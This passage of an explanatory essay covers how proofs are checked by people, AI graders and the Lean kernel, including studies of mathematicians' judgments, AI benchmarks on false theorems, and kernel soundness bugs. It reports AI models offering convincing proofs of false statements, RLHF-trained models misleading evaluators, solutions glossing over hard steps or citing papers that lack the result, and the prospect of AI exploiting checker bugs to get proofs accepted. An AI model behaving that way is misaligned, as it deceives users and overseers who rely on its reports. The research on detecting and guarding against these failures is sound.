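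W. D. Maurer, who worked on program verification, answered the paper point by point. He thought that false theorems got published because mathematicians didn't check their proofs by computer. De Millo and colleagues had claimed that formal proofs of real theorems would be impossibly long. Maurer replied that a formal proof can cite earlier theorems, as an informal one does, and is then perhaps ten or a hundred times as long as the informal proof. He calculated that a computer performing a million instructions a second could check the 1,907 pages of formulas in Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* in under two hours. He also argued that people can benefit from a formal proof without reading it, just as they use a compiler without reading the machine code it produces from their programs.

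Maurer conceded one of the paper's main objections, that no proof can show whether a specification describes what people want. But he insisted that this was a separate problem, and that solving it would still leave the mathematical part to do.

De Millo and colleagues answered that there was no objective evidence that verification worked even as well as ordinary testing. Such evidence came later. Lipton (2019) looked back on the paper with "mixed feeling" in *A Polemical Overreach?*, and a reader of his blog pointed to a study that tested compilers on randomly generated programs. The study found bugs in every compiler tested. But after about six years of processor time, it had found no case in which the then-current version of CompCert, a compiler with a formally verified core, produced wrong code.

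Lipton still thinks a proof should explain why a theorem is true and help people prove other theorems. His example is Viazovska's proof about packing balls in eight dimensions, which other mathematicians understood within days and extended to 24 dimensions within a week. The example is a good reason to want readable proofs, but it doesn't show that a checked proof nobody reads is worthless.

The paper's prediction that almost no theorem would ever get a formal proof now looks wrong. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein 2025) quotes it and presents case studies to show that it is now often practical for authors to include such proofs in their papers. A year later, Formal Papers had machine-checked proofs for tens of thousands of papers, though some of these proofs depend on unproved megatheorems.

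### When papers arrive faster than people can read them

The process that De Millo and colleagues describe depends on readers, who were already scarce in 1979. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written preprints covering 372 open problems. Within four days it had withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The preprints attracted readers immediately because the problems were prominent. Papers on minor questions don't attract readers this quickly, and they are becoming cheap to produce. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's results cost very roughly 100 to 1,000 dollars each on average.

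An error in an unread paper does little harm until somebody relies on it, but researchers at the forefront of a subject often have to rely on recent work. Bernstein's list of proof errors includes Daniel Litt's January 2025 account of an attempt to prove a conjecture in which one recent paper after another turned out to be wrong.

Even when readers find a mistake, others may never hear of it. Castillo-Ramirez says that journals rarely publish corrections, so only specialists know about the mistake. That doesn't help newcomers or AI systems that work from the published text, though it may be enough in a small field where everyone talks to each other. He would like each paper to have a public record of reported mistakes, showing whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. He also suggests that journals run an AI check on new submissions and ask referees to examine any concrete objections it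 raises.

Formal checking can now keep up with some of this work. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic cut the time it needs to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem from 11 days to 30 hours. It also reports that Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. A formal proof was finished by 10 November 2026. That theorem fits on one line, so comparing it with its formal statement takes a few minutes. For Formal Papers, people would have to compare the definitions and theorems of some 28,000 papers with their translations, which would take one person about 76 years at one paper a day.

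## Experiments on how people and AI models judge proofs and arguments

Most errors in published papers have got past at least one expert reader. Researchers have studied how experts judge proofs by giving mathematicians short proofs and recording which they accept. More recently, researchers have asked AI models to prove false statements and to grade proofs, and have measured how well the models persuade people.

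### Mathematicians disagree about gaps

Annie and John Selden, who study how people learn mathematics, wrote in 2003 that mathematicians show "remarkably uniform agreement" about whether a proof is valid. They had tested only students, who did no better than chance. Weber (2008) asked eight mathematicians to judge the same four proofs. All eight agreed about two of them, but they split seven to one on another and six to two on the last.

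Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, gave six short proofs to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students. Three of the proofs had clear mistakes, which the mathematicians reliably caught and the students often missed. The mathematicians disagreed about the other three, splitting six to six on one. The two studies shared a proof that the Seldens considered plainly valid, and 14 of the 20 mathematicians accepted it. The studies also shared a proof that the Seldens thought had a gap, and 12 of the 20 rejected it.

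Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 mathematicians about a calculus argument that derives the integral of 1/x from the rule for other powers. If k is not −1, the area under the curve tᵏ between t = 1 and t = x is (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1). As k approaches −1, the curve approaches 1/t and the formula approaches ln x, so the area under 1/t is ln x. For x = 2, for instance, the formula gives about 0.6956 when k is −0.99, and ln 2 is about 0.6931.

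The gap in the calculus argument is its unjustified assumption that the areas approach the area under the limiting curve. The assumption is true in this case but can fail in others. For example, a curve with height n between 0 and 1/n and height 0 everywhere else has area 1 under it for every n. But at any fixed point the height is 0 once n is large enough, so the area under the limiting curve is 0. The phrase "by dominated convergence", which Coretto had to unpack in Lean, covers steps of this kind.

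Eighty of the mathematicians rejected the argument and 29 accepted it. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with 17 percent of the pure mathematicians. The researchers then told everyone about the objection. More than 80 percent of each camp found it reasonable, but 24 of the 29 who had accepted the proof said it did not make the proof invalid. These 24 disagreed with the others about how much an author may leave out, and had not simply overlooked the gap.

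This disagreement seems confined to borderline cases. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62 percent accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39 percent accepted a proof by picture, but more than 98 percent agreed about each of the three ordinary proofs. If one mathematician judges a short proof valid, that is therefore good evidence that it has no obvious error, but weaker evidence that it has no gap.

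### How experts read a proof

Weber's eight mathematicians came across 77 steps they were unsure about. They proved 15 themselves, sketched an informal argument for 33, and tried examples for 19. In a later survey of 54 mathematicians with experience as referees, 43 percent agreed that testing well-chosen examples sometimes gives them enough confidence in a doubtful step to read on, while 28 percent disagreed.

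Checking examples can quickly catch a false step, but it can't show that a step is true in general. 1141n² + 1 is not a perfect square for any positive whole number n up to 10²⁵, but it is for some larger n. Checking examples also doesn't help with gaps, because a true step that nobody has proved passes every test.

Inglis and Alcock used cameras hidden in a computer screen to record where students and mathematicians looked as they read proofs. The students spent 55 percent of their reading time on formulas, and the mathematicians spent 45 percent. The mathematicians also moved back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, presumably to work out why one follows from the other. But eye movements can't show whether a person has understood what they are looking at.

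Mathematicians don't seem to know exactly how they read. In one survey, 92 percent agreed that they often skim a proof in a respected journal for its main ideas before reading it line by line. Yet the mathematicians in the experiment had on average spent half of their reading time before they first looked at the last line. Critics objected that such short proofs don't need skimming, so Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, tracked experts reading whole research papers. They again found no evidence of skimming. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found that people read in almost the same way whether they had been told to check a proof or to understand it. So a referee's account of how carefully they checked a paper may not be reliable.

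The participants in the first eye-tracking study each earned £8, and nothing depended on their answers. Someone whose own theorem relies on a proof may read it much more carefully than they did, or may not check it at all. In a survey of 118 mathematicians, 72 percent agreed that they often believe a proof is correct because it appeared in an academic journal, and 74 percent said they sometimes read published proofs for understanding without checking that they are correct.

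### What the author's name adds

Inglis and Mejía-Ramos asked 190 mathematicians to rate, from 0 to 100, how far three arguments persuaded them. The researchers named each argument's author to a random half of the readers. Mathematicians who saw J. E. Littlewood's name on a picture he had used to justify a theorem about fixed points rated it 17 points higher than those who didn't. Timothy Gowers had argued informally that the digits of π include a million sevens in a row, and readers who saw his name rated that argument about 8 points higher, counting mathematicians and students together. Naming the source of a short textbook proof by induction made no difference to its ratings.

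Two further experiments, with 71 and 214 mathematicians, gave similar results. One used a harder proof by George Pólya instead of the textbook proof, and his name made no difference either. The researchers suggest that an author's reputation matters only when the argument leaves readers uncertain. If so, it should matter most for very long or difficult proofs, but these are too long to use in such an experiment.

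Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, found that mathematicians judged even short proofs differently depending on who was said to have written them. They showed nine mathematicians at one university three proofs with some details missing, and said that a colleague had presented them in a lecture. Most of the mathematicians accepted the proofs, but became more critical when then told that a student had written them. Some of the added criticism is reasonable, since a teacher wants to know whether the student could have supplied the missing details. But one participant said she had read the colleague's version on the assumption that it would be correct.

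The form of an argument can have a similar effect on less experienced readers. Weber cites a 1989 study in which trainee primary-school teachers accepted flawed arguments laid out in the traditional two columns, but rejected valid proofs written as paragraphs. A professional style is much weaker evidence of mathematical training now that an AI model can write in that style whether or not its argument is correct.

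### AI proofs of false statements

The best model released before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just under 5 percent on its six problems, all of which require proofs. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 98 percent on that year's olympiad, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). But the statements to be proved in an olympiad are all true, so these scores don't show what a model does when no proof exists.

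In *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered recent competition problems so that the statements to be proved were false, then asked models for proofs. GPT-5, the best model at the time, accepted the false statement in 29 percent of cases.

A newer test, BrokenArXiv, is based on theorems from the abstracts of research mathematics papers posted between February and April 2026. Its designers changed each theorem so that it would be false if the original was true, for example by reversing an implication. They then asked models to prove the 87 resulting statements. A model passed if it recognized that the statement was false or admitted that it could not prove it. Another AI model marked the answers, which was fairly easy because it only had to decide whether each answer claimed to be a proof.

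| Model | Olympiad 2026 | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 was almost as good as GPT-5.5 at proving true statements, but it offered proofs of false ones about twice as often. So skill at finding proofs doesn't guarantee that a model will notice when no proof exists. The comparison also shows how fast the tendency to offer false proofs can change, and companies have released stronger models since.

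The test is harsher than ordinary use in some ways, because the models could not search the web or run programs and were told to prove the statement, not to say whether it was true. A few of the original theorems may also be wrong, in which case the altered version might be true. None of this is likely to explain a score of 4.5 percent.

### AI graders and expert referees

*Beyond Benchmarks* also compares three AI graders with people. Each model graded olympiad solutions by all three models, including its own, and mathematicians then reviewed the results. The table shows the scores each grader gave.

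| Solutions by | After human review | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

As a grader, GPT-5.4 came very close to the human scores. The other two graders were too generous, especially to the weakest solutions, as expected of graders that recognize good proofs but miss faults in bad ones. A test consisting mostly of correct proofs would hardly reveal this problem, because all three graders gave GPT-5.4's solutions nearly the right score. However, the human scores may not be fully independent, since the reviewers were correcting grades already produced by AI.

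These were competition problems, which graders can score using a marking scheme. *QEDBench* (2026), which covers proofs from late undergraduate and early graduate courses, reports that the usual ways of using AI as a judge agree poorly with expert judgments.

AI graders can also reject correct work. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared AI-written proofs of Euclid's propositions with the proofs in Thomas Heath's edition and flagged 29 apparent errors. Two of the study's authors confirmed 26 of them. In the other three, the judge marked down the AI's proofs of Propositions IX.9 and IX.10 for omitting a case about cubes. Heath's text proves that case, but the statement the AI was given did not include it. About 90 percent of the flags were right, but this check does not show how many errors the judge missed.

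For research-level proofs, the best evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems problems whose solutions they have found but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports on 39 AI solutions to ten problems, refereed by about 30 experts. Each solution had two or three referees, working double-blind. The referees often complained that a solution gave meticulous detail on the routine parts but passed quickly over the hardest step. Some solutions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the result.

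That pattern could mislead a hurried reader, because a few lines checked at random will mostly be routine and correct. If a proof has 100 steps and only one is wrong, a reader who checks 20 of them at random has an 80 percent chance of missing the error. An expert would do better by going straight to the step where earlier attempts failed, but that requires knowing where the difficulty lies.

*ProofCouncil* (2026) gives the results for one of the systems tested, which submitted nine proofs. The referees judged six correct or in need of only minor revisions, found partial progress in another, and rejected two. First Proof doesn't measure how often the referees accepted flawed proofs, because their reports are the only standard of correctness. The referees also disagreed with each other at times. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned their reports into a test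 for AI graders. It discarded one system, whose proofs contained many errors, and then every solution on which the referees disagreed, which left 16 of the 39 solutions. Since dropping one system removes about ten, the referees must have disagreed about roughly a dozen others.

### When persuasion and truth come apart

In some settings, good arguments do persuade people. When psychologists gave groups logic puzzles to solve, the member with the right answer nearly always convinced the rest, even if someone else was more confident. The solutions to these puzzles are short enough for everyone to check, and nobody in the group has trained to defend wrong answers.

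AI companies commonly train models with people's ratings, or with a program that predicts those ratings, so that the models give answers people like more often. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this training when people had only three to ten minutes to judge an AI's answers to questions about a long text, or its solutions to programming problems. After the training, the model convinced people more often but was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and by 18 for the programs.

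Nobody had told the model to deceive. People approve a wrong answer that looks right just as they approve a correct one, so the training reinforces both. The people checking the answers had limited time and might have found more of the mistakes with a whole day, but readers of long proofs are often short of time too.

AI systems have also become very persuasive on subjects where there is no proof to check. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made AI models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

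These experiments measured opinions and donations rather than judgments about proofs, and a mathematician checking a lemma is harder to mislead than a voter hearing about tax policy. But the experiments show that an AI system can be better than any human expert at changing minds without being more reliable.

### How much evidence a convincing argument gives

How much should it count in favour of a claim that someone has made a convincing argument for it? Probability theory answers this with the likelihood ratio:

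P(convincing if true) / P(convincing if false).

The top number is the chance that the author would produce an argument that convinces you if the claim were true, and the bottom number is the chance if it were false. You update your belief by expressing it as odds and multiplying by the ratio. If a claim is as likely to be true as false, the odds are 1 to 1, and a ratio of 4 makes them 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

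The table compares two imaginary authors. The ordinary one convinces you of 90 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, while the skilled one convinces you of 95 percent of true claims and 80 percent of false ones.

| | Ordinary author | Skilled author |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing if true | 90% | 95% |
| Convincing if false | 20% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Chance of truth, if half of all claims are true | 82% | 54% |
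| Chance of truth, if one claim in ten is true | 33% | 12% |

If the skilled author argues for 1,000 claims, of which 500 are true, you find the arguments for 475 of the true claims and 400 of the false ones convincing. Only 475 of the 875 convincing arguments, or 54 percent, have a true conclusion. The skilled author's arguments are more convincing than the ordinary author's, but being convinced by one is much weaker evidence that its conclusion is true.

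You learn more when the skilled author fails to convince you. This happens with 25 of the true claims and 100 of the false ones, so a claim that this author can't make convincing has a 20 percent chance of being true.

The numbers in the table are invented, but the experiments suggest how large the real ones might be. Suppose that readers accept 80 percent of an AI's right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones, a ratio of 2. If training raises acceptance of wrong answers by 24 points, as it did in Wen and colleagues' study, and leaves acceptance of right answers unchanged, the ratio falls to 1.25.

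BrokenArXiv gives a rough ratio for something simpler, whether a model offers a proof at all. GPT-5.5 offered proofs of about 28 percent of the false statements, so even if it offered one for every true statement, the ratio would be only about 3.5. On the same assumption, the ratio would be 1.6 for GPT-5.4 and barely more than 1 for Claude Opus 4.6. If you began 50 percent confident that a statement was true, a proof offered by GPT-5.5 should then raise your confidence to about 78 percent, one by GPT-5.4 to 62 percent, and one by Claude Opus 4.6 to 51 percent. These figures are approximate because the test gives half marks for some answers. Someone who reads and checks the proof gets further evidence, and how much depends on how good they are at finding faults.

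Asking more than one reader helps only if they make different mistakes. If two readers judge the ordinary author's argument independently and both find it convincing, their likelihood ratios multiply to about 20, so a claim that started with a 10 percent chance of being true now has a 69 percent chance. If both readers tend to skip the same hard step, the second adds almost nothing. The same is true of running one AI grader twice, or using two trained on similar data.

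The bottom number in the ratio is hard to estimate for real arguments because people rarely find out how many false arguments have convinced them. It is low for mathematicians judging short proofs with plain errors, but none of these studies measured it for long proofs by an unfamiliar AI system. It also depends on what the system's developers reward. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that in First Proof's third batch, released on 14 October 2026, a wrong solution could get a negative score, while a blank solution or one presented as partial got zero for correctness. This gives developers a reason to build systems that hold back doubtful proofs, but only if the graders notice the errors. Otherwise, the highest scores go to systems whose wrong proofs are the most convincing.

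## What a machine-checked proof guarantees, and how the checkers have failed

A proof assistant's kernel applies the same rules to every proof, no matter who wrote it or how convincing it sounds. Readers no longer have to trust the author or the referees to have noticed every gap, but they do have to trust the formal statement, the axioms and the software. In November 2026 Buzzard published four questions on his Xena blog to ask when told that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it: Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated, without extra axioms? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

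### What happens when a kernel accepts a proof

In Lean, each statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. A proof that P implies Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Suppose h proves that every number divisible by 4 is even, and p proves that 12 is divisible by 4. Applying h to 12 and p gives a proof that 12 is even.

To check this proof, the kernel works out the type of each part. When h is applied to 12, its next argument must be a proof that 12 is divisible by 4. p has that type, so the whole expression has the type "12 is even", and the kernel compares this with the theorem's statement. If p proved only that 12 is divisible by 3, the kernel would reject the expression. A long proof is a very large expression of the same kind.

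A lucky guess that the kernel accepts is therefore as valid as a proof that took years. But the kernel checks only the expression it receives. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that its acceptance does not show that the informal proof behind the translated expression was correct.

### Does the formal statement match?

Buzzard gives an example of Lean code that seems to define Fermat's Last Theorem. In ordinary notation, it reads: for all a, b, c and n in ℕ, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But in Lean, ℕ contains 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides are 0, so the statement is false. The real theorem is about positive whole numbers, and adding the conditions a > 0, b > 0 and c > 0 repairs the definition.

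Lean accepts the faulty definition because a definition can state something false. Lean would not accept a proof of that statement, so anyone who tried to prove it would probably discover the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can be proved. If someone tried to exclude the zeros by requiring a > c, aⁿ alone would be larger than cⁿ, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines for a statement named "FermatsLastTheorem".

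Mathematicians who know Lean can usually spot such mistakes in a short statement. Spotting them is much harder when Mathlib lacks the definitions the statement needs. When Buzzard wrote, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

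Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence by far for Axiom's statement is that Axiom proved it. If one of the definitions accidentally described the wrong group, the right group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This is a good argument against most random slips, but not against those that weaken the theorem, such as a definition loose enough to let in groups that don't belong on the list.

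Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an AI-written website's audit of its own 26 Lean files, based on Buzzard's questions. AI agents compared each claim on the site with the formal statement behind it. Most matched, but thirteen claims that went further than the files did were corrected, and twenty more were listed to deal with later. In most of those twenty, the file proved an exact result about its own formal definition, but the page described it as a fact about the real thing the definition stands for.

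Paulson has long thought that this kind of mistake matters more than faults in the software. In a mailing-list discussion with Schmalz and Mark, he wrote that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoiled by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties.

### Does the code compile?

When Lean compiles a file, it runs the programs that fill in routine steps and passes the results to the kernel. If any step fails, Lean reports an error. Whether a file compiles should be the easiest question to answer, because anyone can download the code and try.

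Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on his own machine. He told the company that he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there. He had also put the code in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. Compiling a Lean file can run any program its author put there, including one that deletes the user's files.

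Some newer projects are larger still. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, mentions a proof of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He concedes that the current way of running independent checkers won't work at that size. Most people will have to rely on someone else's report that the code for proofs like these compiled.

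Changes to Lean can stop a file from compiling without casting doubt on its theorem. This had happened to two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files under the newest version of Lean, and both were easy to repair without changing any statement. But only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions named the version of Lean to use, so a reader following the others might have seen errors and wrongly blamed the mathematics.

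### Which axioms does the proof use?

Most Lean proofs rely on at most three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians treat equivalent things as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. The third, a form of the axiom of choice, provides an element of any nonempty type. Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms should show no others. An extra axiom could contradict these or could amount to assuming the theorem, and either would make the proof worthless.

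The list of axioms a proof uses depends on its library, so it can change even when the file doesn't. Artificial Wasteland gives a one-line theorem about remainders that uses two axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and all three under 4.36.0. The proof relies on a fact about comparing whole numbers, and the newer version uses a different library proof of that fact. Eight theorems on the site had changed in this way. They were still correct, but the site had said they didn't need the axiom of choice.

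The list is also only as reliable as the program that prints it. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to trick the user or exploit a fault. It classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. For an honest proof, the check marks in Lean's editor are enough in everyday use. For a possibly malicious one, the manual recommends a separate tool called comparator. The user supplies the statement in their own file, and comparator confirms that the submitted code proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms.

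Trusting the axioms also means trusting that the logic cannot prove a contradiction. Hales reassures mathematicians by comparing Lean's type theory with set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Both arose in response to a paradox that Bertrand Russell found in 1901. A set of all sets that don't contain themselves would contain itself exactly when it didn't. Set theory avoids the paradox by having no axiom that creates this set, and type theory avoids it with grammar rules that don't allow the set to be defined. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate each system into the other, provided that set theory also has axioms for inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations.

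These translations show that if either system is consistent, so is the other. Two consistent systems can still disagree about particular theorems. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, rule this out for statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, by showing that Lean's logic can prove such a statement exactly when set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals can. This covers Fermat's Last Theorem and a good deal of analysis, because a set of whole numbers can encode a real number. If these axioms are consistent, nobody can prove that from the axioms themselves. But a contradiction in Lean's logic would mean a contradiction in a system that set theorists have studied for decades.

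### Does a second kernel agree?

Even when the logic is consistent, a kernel that applies it incorrectly can accept an invalid proof, and most widely used proof assistants have had soundness bugs. In a 2016 message quoted by Kubota, Makarius Wenzel, one of Isabelle's main developers, told its users that it was wrong to assume any system of Isabelle's kind was "100% correct". Mark, in the discussion with Schmalz and Paulson, thought that most or perhaps all HOL-family systems had at some stage mishandled delicate operations such as substituting one expression for another.

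Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, roughly ranks proof checkers by soundness, with HOL Light and HOL4 first. Isabelle has had more bugs than those two, but still few, and "certain other systems" have had far more. He mentions several bugs in Rocq that involved recursive functions. Paulson created Isabelle, so he is not a neutral judge, but he admits its bugs and ranks two other systems above it.

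The best-known failure concerned the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is about a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 3, repeating the rule gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has found an exception. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

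*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that when the kernel processed one complicated kind of definition, it failed to check the types of some of the parts. The Collatz disproof put a meaningless expression in one of those unchecked parts. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain contradiction, which showed that the problem had nothing to do with Collatz. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same bug could also have been used to prove the conjecture. The developers had a fix an hour after his report.

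The proof had also passed nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda checked the place that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it accept the nonsensical expression. Bailey's project had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

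A second kernel helps only if it has different bugs from the first. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because that part of its code was translated from the official code. Even when two kernels have unrelated bugs, someone trying to fool both can search for a proof that exploits both bugs, and an AI system that keeps trying until its proof passes may end up doing the same.

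Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched Lean's kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found several other mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list twelve kernel changes, including fixes for five definite soundness bugs and one possible one. Two of the five, including the one behind the Collatz "disproof", would have affected people who used comparator without a separate kernel. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all the mistakes Selsam found.

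A mistake in an ordinary proof could not trigger any of these bugs. To exploit them, a program had to bypass the part of Lean that normally checks definitions before the kernel sees them. Some people suggested forbidding such programs, but de Moura rejects this because an attacker could get around the restriction and the design depends on the kernel rejecting bad input from any source. The record is therefore worrying for proofs by an author who might cheat, but it does little to undermine the thousands of theorems people had formalized in good faith.

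### Kernels with a proof of their own

In October 2026 Lean began to ship with con-leche, a kernel that cannot have this kind of bug if its consistency proof is correct. Anthropic's Claude wrote the kernel and proved it consistent, supervised by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, which develops Lean.

The proof uses a model in set theory that interprets every type as a set and every object of that type as a member of the set. A false statement becomes the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of a false statement, that proof would correspond to a member of the empty set, which has no members. So it is enough to show that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted this way.

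Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that he first had Claude modify nanoda to justify each step in set theory as it checked a proof. This would have guaranteed the particular proofs it accepted, but not the program in general, and the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. Con-leche doesn't need this bookkeeping because one proof covers every run. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads, and executes about 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

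The consistency proof still assumes that the set theory used in the model is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so a bug in the kernel could in principle have let a mistake through. The proof also concerns con-leche's source code, but the computer runs a compiled version that relies on supporting software, called the runtime, to handle memory and large numbers.

The runtime can have faults. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes how Claude tested a verified program for compressed files with about 106 million inputs over some 19 hours and found a memory error in the Lean runtime beneath it. In September 2026, Ilunga's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* used a different runtime fault to make Lean display check marks beside a bogus proof a few lines long, although the kernel itself was not at fault.

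To guard against such faults, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has its own compiler and runtime, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A runtime fault would now have to affect both versions in the same way to go unnoticed. A single command checks a project with the official kernel, a version of it that stops if memory becomes corrupted, and four other checkers: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. All six accepted Artificial Wasteland's 26 files.

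Lean FRO's plan for the year is to make such checks routine for everyone who uses Lean, not only experts. The Lean Kernel Arena runs checkers on the same tests, and by December it had 36, including ones written in Haskell, C# and assembly language. Using more kernels can't resolve Buzzard's question about the statement, since all of them would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

### Whether proofs should be stored

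Paulson and de Moura draw opposite lessons from the Collatz affair. Isabelle and HOL Light use the LCF architecture, which Robin Milner invented in the 1970s. In these systems, a theorem is a protected kind of data that only the kernel can create. For example, the kernel can create the theorem "Q" from the theorems "P implies Q" and "P". The system can then discard the steps that led to "Q". Lean and Rocq instead keep the whole proof so that a separate program can check it later. Paulson calls this the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn.

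Paulson thinks storing proofs is wasteful, because they take up a great deal of memory and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. He also observes that systems with stored proofs tend to build complicated features, such as recursive definitions, into the kernel. Isabelle constructs them from a few simple principles outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction. This is tedious, but it keeps the kind of machinery that contained the Lean bug out of the kernel.

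De Moura replies that independent checking still works, because the false disproof needed two different bugs in two programs, one of which was out of date. The bug hunt also supports him, since nanoda caught every mistake that Selsam found. But this isn't quite the case Paulson asked for, because Selsam was looking for bugs, and nobody had presented a false theorem that nanoda then exposed.

Both designs depend on some program being correct. As Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* points out, a wrong rule in an LCF kernel is as fatal as a faulty checker of stored proofs. Both designs can have a verified kernel, and Paulson mentions Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. His advice to keep kernels simple is sound for both, and the Lean developers are now simplifying theirs.

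Stored proofs are most useful when the reader has reason to distrust the author, because the reader can test them with a checker of their own choice instead of relying on the program that produced them. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes an imaginary contractor who is paid to deliver a verified operating system, cuts corners, and hides this by tampering with how the proof assistant displays formulas. Paulson thought that designing a proof assistant against such attacks "smacks of paranoia". Four years later, Lean's manual recommends treating any unreviewed AI proof much as if it came from such a contractor.

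A checker is more independent the less it shares with the original system. In a mailing-list exchange with Makarius, Mark and Nipkow (2016), Randy Pollack wrote that absolute certainty is impossible with so much software and hardware involved, but that independent checking somewhat improves confidence. Tobias Nipkow answered that Isabelle could produce stored proofs too, but that the code for handling them shared much of its infrastructure with the rest of the system.

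### Whether AI systems cheat, and what kind of trust this is

An AI system rewarded for accepted proofs might learn to exploit a bug in the checker instead of proving the theorem. Breitner calls this concern theoretical. He wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions to do so, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. This is some evidence, since he follows Lean's development closely. But a successful exploit would look like an ordinary accepted proof until somebody rechecked it, and until that autumn few people rechecked proofs with several kernels. Verified kernels make it easier to find out whether an exploit has succeeded, because people can now use them to recheck old proofs, as they did with the Riemann proof in November.

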